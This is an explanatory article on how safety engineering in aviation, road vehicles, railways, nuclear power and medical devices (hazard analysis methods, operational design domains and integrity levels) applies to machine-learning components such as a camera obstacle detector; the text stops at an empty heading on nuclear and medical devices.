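# What AI assurance borrows from aviation, automotive, railway, nuclear and medical safety engineering

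## Five industries and the problem of trusting software

Safety assurance means showing that a system poses an acceptably low risk to people, both before they rely on it and for as long as they do. The aviation, automotive, railway, nuclear and medical device industries have long practised it, each with its own standards, regulators and vocabulary, and much of that practice now concerns software. The established methods developed around software that follows rules written by people. Engineers now want to equip the same machines with machine-learning models, whose behaviour a computer derives from examples. People working on the safety of general-purpose AI (models with no single function, such as large language models) have also started to borrow from the established methods.

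People working on AI assurance are interested in these industries because of their safety records. Commercial jets, for example, had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies. At that rate, a passenger who took one flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

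### Hazard, risk and two kinds of failure

A hazard is a system state or behaviour that can lead to harm in some circumstances. *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système* (Quéré and Baufreton, 2017), a talk for a French group that compared safety standards across industries, uses the loss of a car's headlamps as an example. The loss is a hazard, but in daylight it hurts nobody. On an unlit road at night it becomes a hazardous event, and whether it leads to harm, in this case an injury, depends partly on whether the driver can stop somewhere safe.

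Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. This definition, which the National Academies adapt from an international guide to safety terms, covers both very rare reactor meltdowns and fairly common car crashes. Engineers consider a system safe when its risk is below the level that society will tolerate for that use. That level depends on the context. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted a risk that no airline could expose its passengers to today.

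IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin sets out its definitions in a mailing-list post, *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018). A random hardware failure results from physical degradation, which Ladkin sums up as "your kit breaks". Nobody can tell when a particular relay will burn out, but relays in a large batch burn out at a predictable rate, so engineers can measure that rate, use it in calculations and fit a spare. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the specification, the design or the operating procedures. It recurs whenever the cause recurs, and engineers can remove it only by changing the design or the procedure, not by replacing a part with an identical one.

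Software fails only systematically, because code does not wear out. (A chip can corrupt a stored program, but that is a failure of the chip.) Suppose a program controls a car's headlamps and shuts them off when no thermometer is fitted, which its author represented as a reading of minus 40 degrees. Every car of that model has the same mistake, so on the first night that reaches minus 40, all of those in the area lose their headlamps together. A second controller running the same program would fail at the same moment as the first. The failures might look random to an observer, but only the timing of such cold nights is random.

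According to IEC 61508, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee. The industries have therefore relied heavily on development assurance, which is confidence in software based on how rigorously people specified, wrote and checked it.

### Written code and trained models

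A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm sets from examples. In supervised learning each example pairs an input *x*, say a camera image, with a label *u*, say "pedestrian". Training looks for parameter values θ that make the model's answers h(*x*; θ) agree with the labels. It does so by reducing a loss, which in a simple case is the average error over the *n* examples:

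L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( h(xᵢ; θ), uᵢ )

Here ℓ measures how wrong a single answer is. A modern vision model may have millions or billions of parameters. When training ends, engineers can freeze them and install the result like any other program. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other organisations, covers only models that finish learning before they enter service, as a reasonable first step towards certification.

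Even faultless training leaves errors, which the white paper traces to three sources. The best available parameter setting may still fall short of the ideal function (approximation error). The training examples are only a sample of what the camera will see (estimation error). The search for good parameters may stop at a setting that is merely decent (optimisation error). None of these errors can be fixed by correcting a single line of code, as a programmer might fix an ordinary bug.

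Delseny and colleagues name two basic differences between machine learning and conventional software. A trained model's behaviour is determined by data rather than written instructions, and learning algorithms are stochastic, whereas classical ones are essentially deterministic. The randomness comes from the selection of examples and the training procedure. Once frozen, a vision model will ordinarily give the same answer to the same image every time, so its mistakes recur in every copy, as the headlamp bug does. Engineers' knowledge of the model is then largely statistical. They may know, for example, that it was right on 95% of its test images, but they have no rule for predicting which images it will get wrong next.

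A reviewer of written code can look for the lines that deal with pedestrians, but the National Academies point out that no one can inspect a large network's parameters for gaps in what the model covers. Their study also contrasts a 5 percent error rate, which is excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards require of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts errors per image and the second counts failures per hour of operation. Still, at a 5 percent error rate, a network processing 30 camera images a second would make 5,400 errors an hour. Most might be harmless, or the next image might correct them, but someone has to demonstrate this.

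A model can also do harm when nothing is broken. A camera system can miss a pedestrian against a low sun even when its hardware is sound and its software is doing exactly what its designers intended. A harmful limit of a system that is working as designed is called a performance insufficiency. According to Delseny and colleagues, the car industry recognized between 2016 and 2018 that such limits needed separate treatment, while it was revising ISO 26262, its standard on failures in vehicle electronics. That work led to ISO 21448. When a trained model misses something, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is a mistake in training or a limit of the design, but the miss will recur in the same conditions either way.

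### The industries and their standards

The five industries differ in who grants approval, who operates the product and how many copies of it are in use. The fleet sizes below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| | Aviation | Road vehicles | Railways | Nuclear power | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, US); European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | National authorities, many applying United Nations vehicle rules; National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (US) | EU Agency for Railways with national authorities; Federal Railroad Administration (US) | National regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA, US); national authorities in the EU |
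| Main software standards | DO-178C | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 | EN 50126, EN 50129, EN 50716 | IEC 61513, IEC 60880 | IEC 62304, ISO 14971 |
| Who approves the product | The aviation authority, before service | Europe: a type-approval authority. US: the maker certifies its own vehicles | In Europe, a rail authority, drawing on independent assessment | The national regulator, which licenses the plant | US: the FDA, for most higher-risk devices. EU: an outside "notified body", except for most low-risk devices |
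| Does a safe state exist? | Not in flight; on the ground the aircraft can stop | Partly: a car can stop, but a stopped car in a live lane is a danger | Usually: a stopped train | Yes: a reactor that is shut down, provided cooling continues | Depends on the device: many scanners can stop, a ventilator cannot |
| Who operates it | Professional pilots | Members of the public with a licence | Professional drivers and signallers | Licensed control-room staff | Clinicians, and patients at home |
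| Units in service | Tens of thousands of airliners | Over a billion vehicles | Around 100,000 locomotives and trainsets, or more | Just over 400 power reactors | Many millions, of very different kinds |

The more units an industry operates, the more often a rare software fault will occur somewhere among them. Suppose every unit had a fault that appeared once in a billion operating hours. It would appear about once a day across the world's cars, if each were driven an hour a day, roughly once a decade across airliners, and about once every three centuries across power reactors.

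The standards in the table divide the work differently. DO-178C covers airborne software and leaves the aircraft and its systems to companion documents. In the railway set, EN 50126 covers reliability and safety over a system's whole life, EN 50129 covers electronic signalling, and EN 50716 covers software. EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) by the European electrotechnical standards committee, replaced both EN 50128, which much of the literature still cites, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains. According to the Austrian edition, OVE's *Bahnanwendungen* (2024), national bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw the two older standards. IEC 61513 sets requirements for a nuclear plant's instrumentation and control as a whole, and IEC 60880 sets them for the software that performs its most safety-critical functions. Makers of medical devices use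 IEC 62304 for the software life cycle and ISO 14971 for managing risk.

Several of these standards descend from IEC 61508, which was first published in 1998, with a second edition in 2010. Voting on a third edition of its software part closed on 13 November 2026. According to its scope, the first objective of IEC 61508 is to "facilitate the development" of standards for particular sectors, and the second is to serve where no such standard exists (IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026)). ISO 26262 adapts it for cars, and ISO 21448 later complemented ISO 26262. The software-tool company itemis lists EN 50129 and EN 50716 as the railway derivatives. For nuclear power, the introduction to the current IEC 61513 (IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2026)) presents that standard and its companions as the nuclear implementation of IEC 61508.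 However, one of the nuclear standards, IEC 60880, dates from 1986, before IEC 61508 existed, and the committee fitted it into the family afterwards.

DO-178C does not derive from IEC 61508. The National Academies place it among the standards that expand on IEC 61508, but the first DO-178 came out in the early 1980s, before IEC 61508, and *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives DO-178 a separate origin. Accounts of the medical standard IEC 62304 also conflict. LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, calls it a derivative of IEC 61508, while itemis assigns it to a separate body of standards with comparable principles. The itemis description fits better, since device makers take their approach to risk from ISO 14971, which is not based on IEC 61508.

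The standards' origins show in what they require. Quéré and Baufreton group the automotive, nuclear, railway and industrial automation standards together because all four prescribe means, such as testing methods and rules for design and programming. DO-178C, the aviation standard, mainly sets objectives that the developer has to meet. A carmaker and an aircraft maker can therefore largely agree on what safe software is and still have to give their assessors rather different evidence.

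### One detector, three vehicles

Cars, trains and aircraft could all use a forward-facing camera that feeds a trained model. The model marks people, vehicles and other objects in the path ahead, and its output can trigger the brakes. In cars this is automatic emergency braking, which already depends heavily on camera systems that use machine learning. On a train it would take over part of the driver's job of watching the line. Delseny and colleagues regard obstacle detection as mandatory for the newest autonomous train projects, which have to cope with an open environment. On an aircraft it would work during taxiing, when the objects ahead include tugs, ground crew and other aircraft.

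Assurance has much the same parts in each industry. Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder (2021), in *Towards a Cross-domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems*, found enough common ground between the industries' standards to outline a single process for all of them, from the first hazard analysis to certification. Engineers begin by finding hazards and stating the conditions in which the system is meant to work. They grade the risk and give each function an integrity level, which sets how much rigour it needs. They assure development by tracing written code to its requirements or, for a trained model, by controlling its data and training, an approach known as learning assurance. They test the system, and they choose an architecture with backups, monitors or a safe state to limit the damage if a component still fails. The maker then has to argue that the system is acceptably safe,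 often in a structured document called a safety case, and in most of these industries someone outside the company decides whether to approve it. The last part covers operation, including updates, incidents and accidents.

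## Finding hazards and defining the operating environment

Hazard analysis is an organised search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers begin it early, while they can still change the design cheaply, and repeat it as the design becomes more detailed. The four common methods differ mainly in whether the analyst starts from a part, an accident, a flow of material or data, or a command.

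### Failed parts and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's individual parts. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, credit NASA with developing it in 1971, although Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, trace its use back to the 1940s. Analysts list what each part should do and how it could fail, then work out how each failure would affect the whole system. They then rate the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of noticing the failure in time, each from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, which sets the order in which the team deals with the failures.

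Suppose the obstacle detector's camera has a heater that keeps its lens clear. A broken heater might score 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 108. A mounting bracket that works loose and tilts the camera might have the same severity but be rarer, scoring 2 for likelihood, and much harder to notice, scoring 8 for difficulty of detection. Its total is 144, so the team would deal with the bracket first.

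Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event down to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s to study the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. Analysts connect causes with ANDs and ORs until they reach events that they have no need to break down further. A short tree for a car with automatic emergency braking might look like this:

```
Nobody and nothing brakes in time for a person in the car's path
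└─ AND
   ├─ D: the driver does not brake in time
   └─ OR (automatic braking does not act)
      ├─ C: the camera delivers no image
      ├─ M: the model reports a clear path
      └─ B: the brake command is lost in the wiring
```

The analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the event at the top. This tree has three: D with C, D with M, and D with B. If the events are rare and independent, the probability of the top event is roughly

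P(D) × [P(C) + P(M) + P(B)]

Engineers can estimate C and B from the breakdown rates of cameras and cables, but M has no such rate. If the model misses one person in 1,000 on its test images, and the camera and the wiring each fail in one encounter in a million, M accounts for 99.8 percent of the sum in brackets, yet the tree doesn't break M down into causes.

The multiplication is also doubtful, because the same condition can make both the driver and the camera fail. If the driver fails to brake in one encounter in 100, the formula gives a combined failure in about one encounter in 100,000. But a low sun both dazzles the driver and washes out the camera image. If each then misses one person in ten, both will miss one in 100, a thousand times the calculated rate.

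FMEA leaves a similar gap. When the model misses a pedestrian because of a performance insufficiency, an analyst checking each part for breakdowns will find none. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, count misclassified and missed objects among the failures that a bottom-up analysis has to handle, so the analyst can enter "model misses a pedestrian" in the table. But there is still no broken part to list as the cause, and the row is the same whether the pedestrian was in glare, in fog or behind a van.

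### Deviations and commands

Chemical engineers took a different approach in the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) dates to 1974. A team of specialists divides the plant into nodes, such as a pipe or a pump, and combines the attributes of each node, such as flow, with a fixed set of guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, other than. "No flow" and "more flow" are deviations from the design, and for each one the team looks for causes, consequences and remedies.

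The guide words also work on data. For the obstacle detector, "no" means a missed person, and "other than" means a person whom the model labels as a lamp-post. "As well as" means a phantom obstacle beside the real ones, which could make a car brake hard in front of a lorry. The team can list all of these errors without assuming that anything has broken. The results still depend on the team's imagination, because someone has to think of conditions such as glare.

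System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest of the four. Nancy Leveson has developed it since 2004 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for systems in which software and people share control. Analysts treat an accident as a loss of control, which may or may not involve a failure. They proceed in four steps:

1. They name the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the detector fitted to a train, one hazard is that the train approaches a person on the track and can no longer stop short. Turned round, this becomes a constraint: the train must brake while it still has room to stop.
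2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands what, and what feedback comes back. Here the model reports to a braking controller, which commands the brakes, and a driver or a control room supervises.
3. They go through each command and consider when it would be unsafe to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. One unsafe control action is: *the braking controller commands the brakes too late when a person is on the track ahead*.
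4. They work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

In the last step, the analysts might suggest that glare hid the person from the model. They might also notice that a train at 120 km/h, braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, needs almost 800 metres to stop. If the camera can make out a person no more than 300 metres away, the train will still hit people even when the model is right every time and every component meets its specification. On the aircraft, analysts would also have to ask when braking is dangerous. A phantom obstacle that stops a taxiing aircraft is a nuisance, but the same command late in the take-off run could send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

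Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared FMEA, fault trees and STPA in an experiment in which 21 students applied them to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but they took longer. The three methods did not differ significantly in how easy the students found them to use. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) repeats a claim by Leveson and a co-author that STPA takes less time than the older methods. That could still be true, since the students were beginners, but the claim comes from the people who developed STPA. None of the three test systems contained machine learning.

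Companies can use more than one hazard analysis method. The self-driving car company Waymo, in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), lists fault trees, FMEA and STPA among its techniques. It thought STPA might be better for finding dangerous interactions, including those caused by a deficiency in the intended function.

### Trials on systems that learn

Researchers who tried these methods on machine learning repeatedly found that they could analyse a model's surroundings much better than the model itself. Qi and colleagues studied an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a trained detector to find its dock. An ordinary HAZOP identified useful deviations. For example, if no data arrives from the camera, the vehicle may drift off course, and an acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup. The HAZOP also identified misclassification as a cause, but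 the researchers could not analyse it further because the system diagram had no node for labelling images or training the model. They therefore added one level of analysis for the model's development and another for its internal layers. At the development level, they identified wrong labels, missing data and deliberately poisoned data.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found a similar gap in ordinary STPA. It identified only some of the hazards found by an extended version that also covers the development process and the model's finer functions. The extended version was slower and more complicated, and its designers made the comparison themselves.

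In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues ran both FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image generator at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with content filters, and use by an artist. Each analysis of one stage took 10 to 12 hours. They listed 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA across the three stages. Both methods led them to notice that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA led them to consider that the ethics team might hand over its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. They had based the FMEA on the steps of data preparation, which did not include the handover between the two teams. They left the model's architecture out of both analyses, partly because it is hard to break into components or to draw as a control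 structure.

Practitioners had foreseen that problem. In the summer of 2022, the same research group interviewed 30 people from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022). The interviewees liked the structure of both methods but pointed out that FMEA gives no systematic way to think about how people and a model interact. One research scientist said that the functions inside a large model have no clear boundaries. Some doubted that STPA's control loops could represent social relationships accurately. These were first impressions, as nobody in the interviews carried out a full analysis.

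A recent medical example shows that these methods can find many hazards outside the model itself. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-armed robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays, when staff have to stay clear of the radiation. The analysis combined STPA with SHARD, which adapts HAZOP for computer systems and uses the guide words omission, commission, early, late and value. Many of the hazards involved no failed component. SHARD revealed steps in the wrong order, such as an arm moving before the system had checked the patient's posture. STPA revealed things people might reasonably do at the wrong moment, such as a radiographer confirming too soon or a patient shifting in discomfort.

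The team tightened all 19 of the robot's existing requirements and added eight. Three of the new ones came from SHARD alone, three from STPA alone and two from both, which is a good reason to use more than one method. But the analysts worked from a model of the procedure, so nobody yet knows which hazards both methods missed.

The main practical objection to STPA is the effort it takes. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), earlier researchers found it potentially useful but too slow for rapid software development, and developers often lacked the expertise to use it. But *From Silos to Systems* (2024) concludes from three case studies that STPA's steps apply readily to AI systems, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) extends the method to the most capable general-purpose models.

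### Safety of the intended functionality

Performance insufficiencies are a central concern of ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO 26262 grades a function by the risk its failure would bring, so its grades do not capture these insufficiencies. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module can receive the lowest classification, which requires only ordinary quality management, and still miss objects on the road.

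Under ISO 21448, engineers look for insufficiencies together with the conditions that trigger them. An insufficiency can lie in performance, such as a camera that cannot cope with glare, or in the specification, such as a missing requirement. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario, such as glare, that sets off the hazardous behaviour. The camera's limitation leads to harm only when there is glare and something on the road to hit.

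*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical automated car driving past a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The car keeps its lane at a speed from which it cannot stop in time. The insufficiency is that the car cannot predict the behaviour of people it cannot see, because its specification omitted hidden areas. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. Nolte and colleagues stress that this mistake has nothing to do with machine learning, and that a car with hand-written software could have it too. If the car does use trained models, fixing the mistake also requires training data that contains labelled hidden areas.

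This seems a real advance on writing "model misses a pedestrian" in an FMEA table. Engineers can test a triggering condition, collect images of it or forbid the car to drive in it. They do have to think of it first, and ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the system copes, and engineers have checked | Area 2: engineers know that the system can cause harm here |
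| **Unknown** | Area 4: the system would cope, but nobody has considered the scenario | Area 3: the system can cause harm, and nobody has realised it |

Engineers shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use. They shrink area 3 by searching it, since each scenario they find moves into area 2, where they can deal with it. *PCICF* (2025) takes from the standard the example of a detector that ignores a person on a skateboard because that person is moving faster than the pedestrians in the training data. This hazard looks obvious once someone has written it down. Nobody can list what remains in area 3, so engineers can never show that it is empty, only that a thorough search has stopped finding new scenarios.

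Some of the search for hazards is now automated. The system in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates layouts with features such as clutter, narrow passages and blocked views, runs them in a simulator, and flags an area 3 scenario whenever the navigation software crosses a safety limit. It can find only hazards that the simulator can represent, so a simulator without realistic glare will never reveal a problem with glare.

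Engineers need to establish whether earlier results still hold in the conditions they already know about. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) offers a statistical test for detectors that use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If a detector keeps its share of false detections (objects that are not there) below a limit in one condition, engineers can use the test to decide, with a stated probability of error, whether it also does so in another. The test does not cover missed pedestrians, for which engineers would need a separate target.

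### Writing down where the system works

A search for hazards needs a boundary, because no one can check every condition. The operational design domain (ODD) sets this boundary by stating the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from road vehicles and appears in the standard that defines the levels of driving automation.

WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, a 2023 framework from the University of Warwick, describes what an ODD should list: fixed features such as road types, moving ones such as other road users, and surroundings such as weather and connectivity. The list should also cover the variety of people the system will encounter, including their skin colour and disabilities. An ODD for the car's obstacle detector might cover two-lane city streets with a limit of 50 km/h, in daylight, with rain up to a stated number of millimetres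 an hour, and with pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users present. The rain limit needs a number because testers can't check a limit of "light rain". If the ODD includes wheelchair users, the training and test images must include them too.

An operational design domain (ODD) defines the conditions a system is designed to operate in. WMG calls the conditions in the area where someone wants to use the system the target operational domain. A car that is safe throughout its ODD may suit Phoenix but not London if London has conditions outside the ODD. How the car should behave needs a separate specification.

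Deciding how finely to divide the operating conditions takes judgement. *When and How Severely* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added noise to a driving model's camera images. A single noise limit for all driving was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. Separate limits would let the car operate in more conditions, but it would then have to recognise which scenario it was in, and it could make mistakes in doing so.

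Aviation has adopted the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) without the road vocabulary. EASA uses the term in its guidance on machine learning, and WMG's framework, which drew on working groups that included Britain's aviation regulator and its main air traffic control provider, recommends ODDs for land, air and sea. A drone below 1,000 feet, for example, meets different scenarios from one in controlled airspace or over houses. WMG expects all three forms of transport to share the concept and the method of defining an ODD, but each to keep its own detailed conditions, safety thresholds and, where necessary, weather models. The framework is a set of recommendations from workshops, and nobody had yet tried it across all three. Its 38 listed contributors include no railway operator or rail regulator, so its recommendations for land mostly concern roads.

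### Why a railway is easier to close

Driverless trains are much older than self-driving cars. The Lille metro has run without drivers since 1983, and London's Docklands Light Railway is another long-standing example. McDermid and colleagues attribute the good record of such systems to their controlled surroundings, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signalling governs every train movement.

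In *Synergies between road and rail transport*, Filip (2022) attributes the difference to how vehicles get permission to move. A car driver may proceed unless something forbids it, such as a red light, but a train may move only when the signalling system or a dispatcher grants it a movement authority, which reserves the stretch of track ahead. On a closed metro, engineers can therefore foresee nearly all the hazards and write a rule for each. Filip calls this rule-based safety and contrasts it with managed safety, which depends on skilled people responding to unforeseen events. He counts nuclear power and aerospace among the industries that rely mainly on rules. A reactor's protection system monitors a fixed set of quantities, such as pressure and temperature, inside a plant that its operator controls. Events outside the plant can still exceed what its designers allowed for, as the tsunami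 at Fukushima did in 2011.

Trains on the open network lie in between. Signalling still keeps them apart, and Filip proposes building automatic driving on top of that protection. The obstacle detector then has to deal only with what the signalling does not control, such as trespassers, fallen trees and cars stuck on level crossings. Taxiing aircraft are similar. They move inside a fenced airfield with clearance from a controller, but tugs and ground crew can still get in their way.

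According to Filip, the railway standards also differ in treating a failure caused by the surroundings as a systematic design fault, whereas ISO 26262 excludes it and ISO 21448 covers it. If a detector missed a person because of glare, the miss would count as a design fault on a train but as a performance insufficiency in a car. Railway engineers already had something close to an ODD, because EN 50129 requires them to state the conditions of use and external influences under which their safety evidence holds. Filip still thinks SOTIF could help with trains that use machine learning, since a list of conditions does not show which ones the model handles badly.

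A carmaker can control very little of the environment its cars drive in. It can narrow the operational design domain (ODD), for instance to motorways in dry weather, but it can start raining during a journey. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay inside its ODD, so they require developers to plan for safe behaviour outside it, including cases where handing control back to a person is infeasible or unethical.

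## Grading risk and setting a safety target

Once engineers know a system's hazards and operating conditions, they have to decide how much effort to put into each function. Developing an aircraft's reading light as carefully as its flight-control computer would be too expensive. Each industry expresses the required effort as an integrity level, and most also limit how often the function may fail dangerously.

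### Aviation: severity alone

Aviation calls its grade a development assurance level (DAL), which depends on the worst effect a failure could have. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts these effects into five classes and gives a probability limit for four of them. The industry standard ARP4754 assigns a DAL letter to each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour, on average | DAL |
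|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin, or some discomfort | About 10⁻³ | D |
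| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

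10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Two of the three inputs to the 10⁻⁹ figure were rough estimates, and the third was a convenient assumption. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed with it have had an acceptable record, but says it is not a target for the accident rate. Meeting it is also not enough, because no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not count if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

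The calculation covers only random failures. For systematic failures, the development assurance level (DAL) is used instead. In a reply to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, EASA explained that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process. Airbus had objected that assigning a DAL is not a safety objective, and EASA accepted the comment only in part. The disagreement matters for trained models because a DAL measures the care taken in development, and nobody has shown that DAL A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

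The grade of an obstacle detector on a taxiing aircraft depends on how much the pilots rely on it and how much harm a failure could cause. If two pilots keep watch and the detector only backs them up, missing a tug significantly reduces the safety margin. This is a major failure condition, so the detector needs DAL C. If the pilots rely on the detector and a miss could kill one ground worker, the condition is hazardous and the level rises to B. If a miss could kill two people on the tug, the condition is catastrophic and the level is A. A phantom obstacle that triggers the brakes late in the take-off run is also catastrophic. Since no single failure may have that effect, designers would need a separate device to block the detector's brake command above taxiing speed. Designers would have good reason to keep the required level low, because aviation guidance for machine learning currently stops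 at DAL C.

### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 grades a car's hazards on three scales, which together give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | |
| Exposure (E) | Very rare situation | Under 1% of driving time | 1 to 10% of driving time | Over 10% of driving time, or almost every trip |
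| Controllability (C) | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm | 90 to 99% can | Fewer than 90% can | |

The standard lists the result for each combination in a table, and adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

Suppose the car's detector fails to report a person on a city street with a limit of 50 km/h. The impact could be fatal, so severity is S3. People cross ahead of the car on almost every trip in town, so exposure is E4. If the detector assists a driver who is watching the road, the driver can usually brake. The fault tree in the previous section assumed that drivers fail to brake in one encounter in 100, which just qualifies as C1. The total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B. In a driverless car, nobody else can brake and few pedestrians can jump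 clear, so controllability is C3 and the total is 10, or ASIL D.

Braking for an obstacle that isn't there needs its own grade. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, it could also kill someone (S3). If the car spends a few percent of its driving time in that situation (E3), and many lorry drivers could not stop in time (C3), the three scores add up to 9, which is ASIL C. In a car with an attentive driver, braking without cause therefore gets a stricter grade than failing to brake.

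The grade depends on how the analyst describes the situation. "A child steps out between parked vans at dusk" is much rarer than "a person crosses ahead", and if the analyst rates it E2, the driverless car's grade falls from D to B. ISO 26262 warns against dividing situations so finely that the grade drops, but analysts still have to judge how finely to divide them.

The standard also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. Under ASIL D, these failures may violate a given safety goal less than once in 10⁸ operating hours. The target for ASIL C is less than once in 10⁷ hours. ASIL B has the same target as ASIL C, but only as a recommendation, and ASIL A has none. These targets do not cover cases where a model overlooks a pedestrian while its chip is working correctly.

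In aviation, the FAA is more sceptical about putting figures on human reactions, and does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability that crew or maintenance staff will make an error. If a design depends on the pilots acting, engineers have to verify that the pilots would get an indication, recognise it and have time to respond. If not, the engineers have to change the system or the task.

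### Railways and general industry: tolerable rates

IEC 61508 works in the opposite direction from aviation. Engineers first decide how often an accident would be tolerable, then calculate how reliable a safety function must be to keep accidents within that limit. The required reliability falls into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | Function called on less than once a year: probability of failure on demand | Function called on more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
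|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a protection system fails when it is needed. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once in ten years without protection, and its owner will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. An automatic shut-off valve can then fail no more than once in every 500 demands, which is a pfd of 0.002 and falls in SIL 2.

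Railways use the hourly column. They start from a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which they will accept a given hazard, and divide it among the functions that could cause the hazard. For the detector on a train, assume a line where trains are slow enough to stop within the camera's range. Assume also that an authority tolerates 5 × 10⁻⁸ avoidable collisions with a person per operating hour, and that a train encounters someone on the track once in 2,000 hours. Without a driver, the detector's failures may contribute no more than that rate, which lies in SIL 3. The share of people it may miss is

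(5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour) ÷ (1/2,000 per hour) = 1 in 10,000

If a driver is also watching and catches nine in ten of the people the detector misses, the detector is allowed to fail ten times as often. Its allowed failure rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in SIL 2, and it can miss one person in 1,000. The model in the earlier fault tree missed one in 1,000 test images, so it would only just meet this limit with a driver, and its miss rate would be ten times too high without one. The limit with a driver also assumes that the driver and the camera fail independently, which they would not do in low sun.

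### Nuclear power and medical devices

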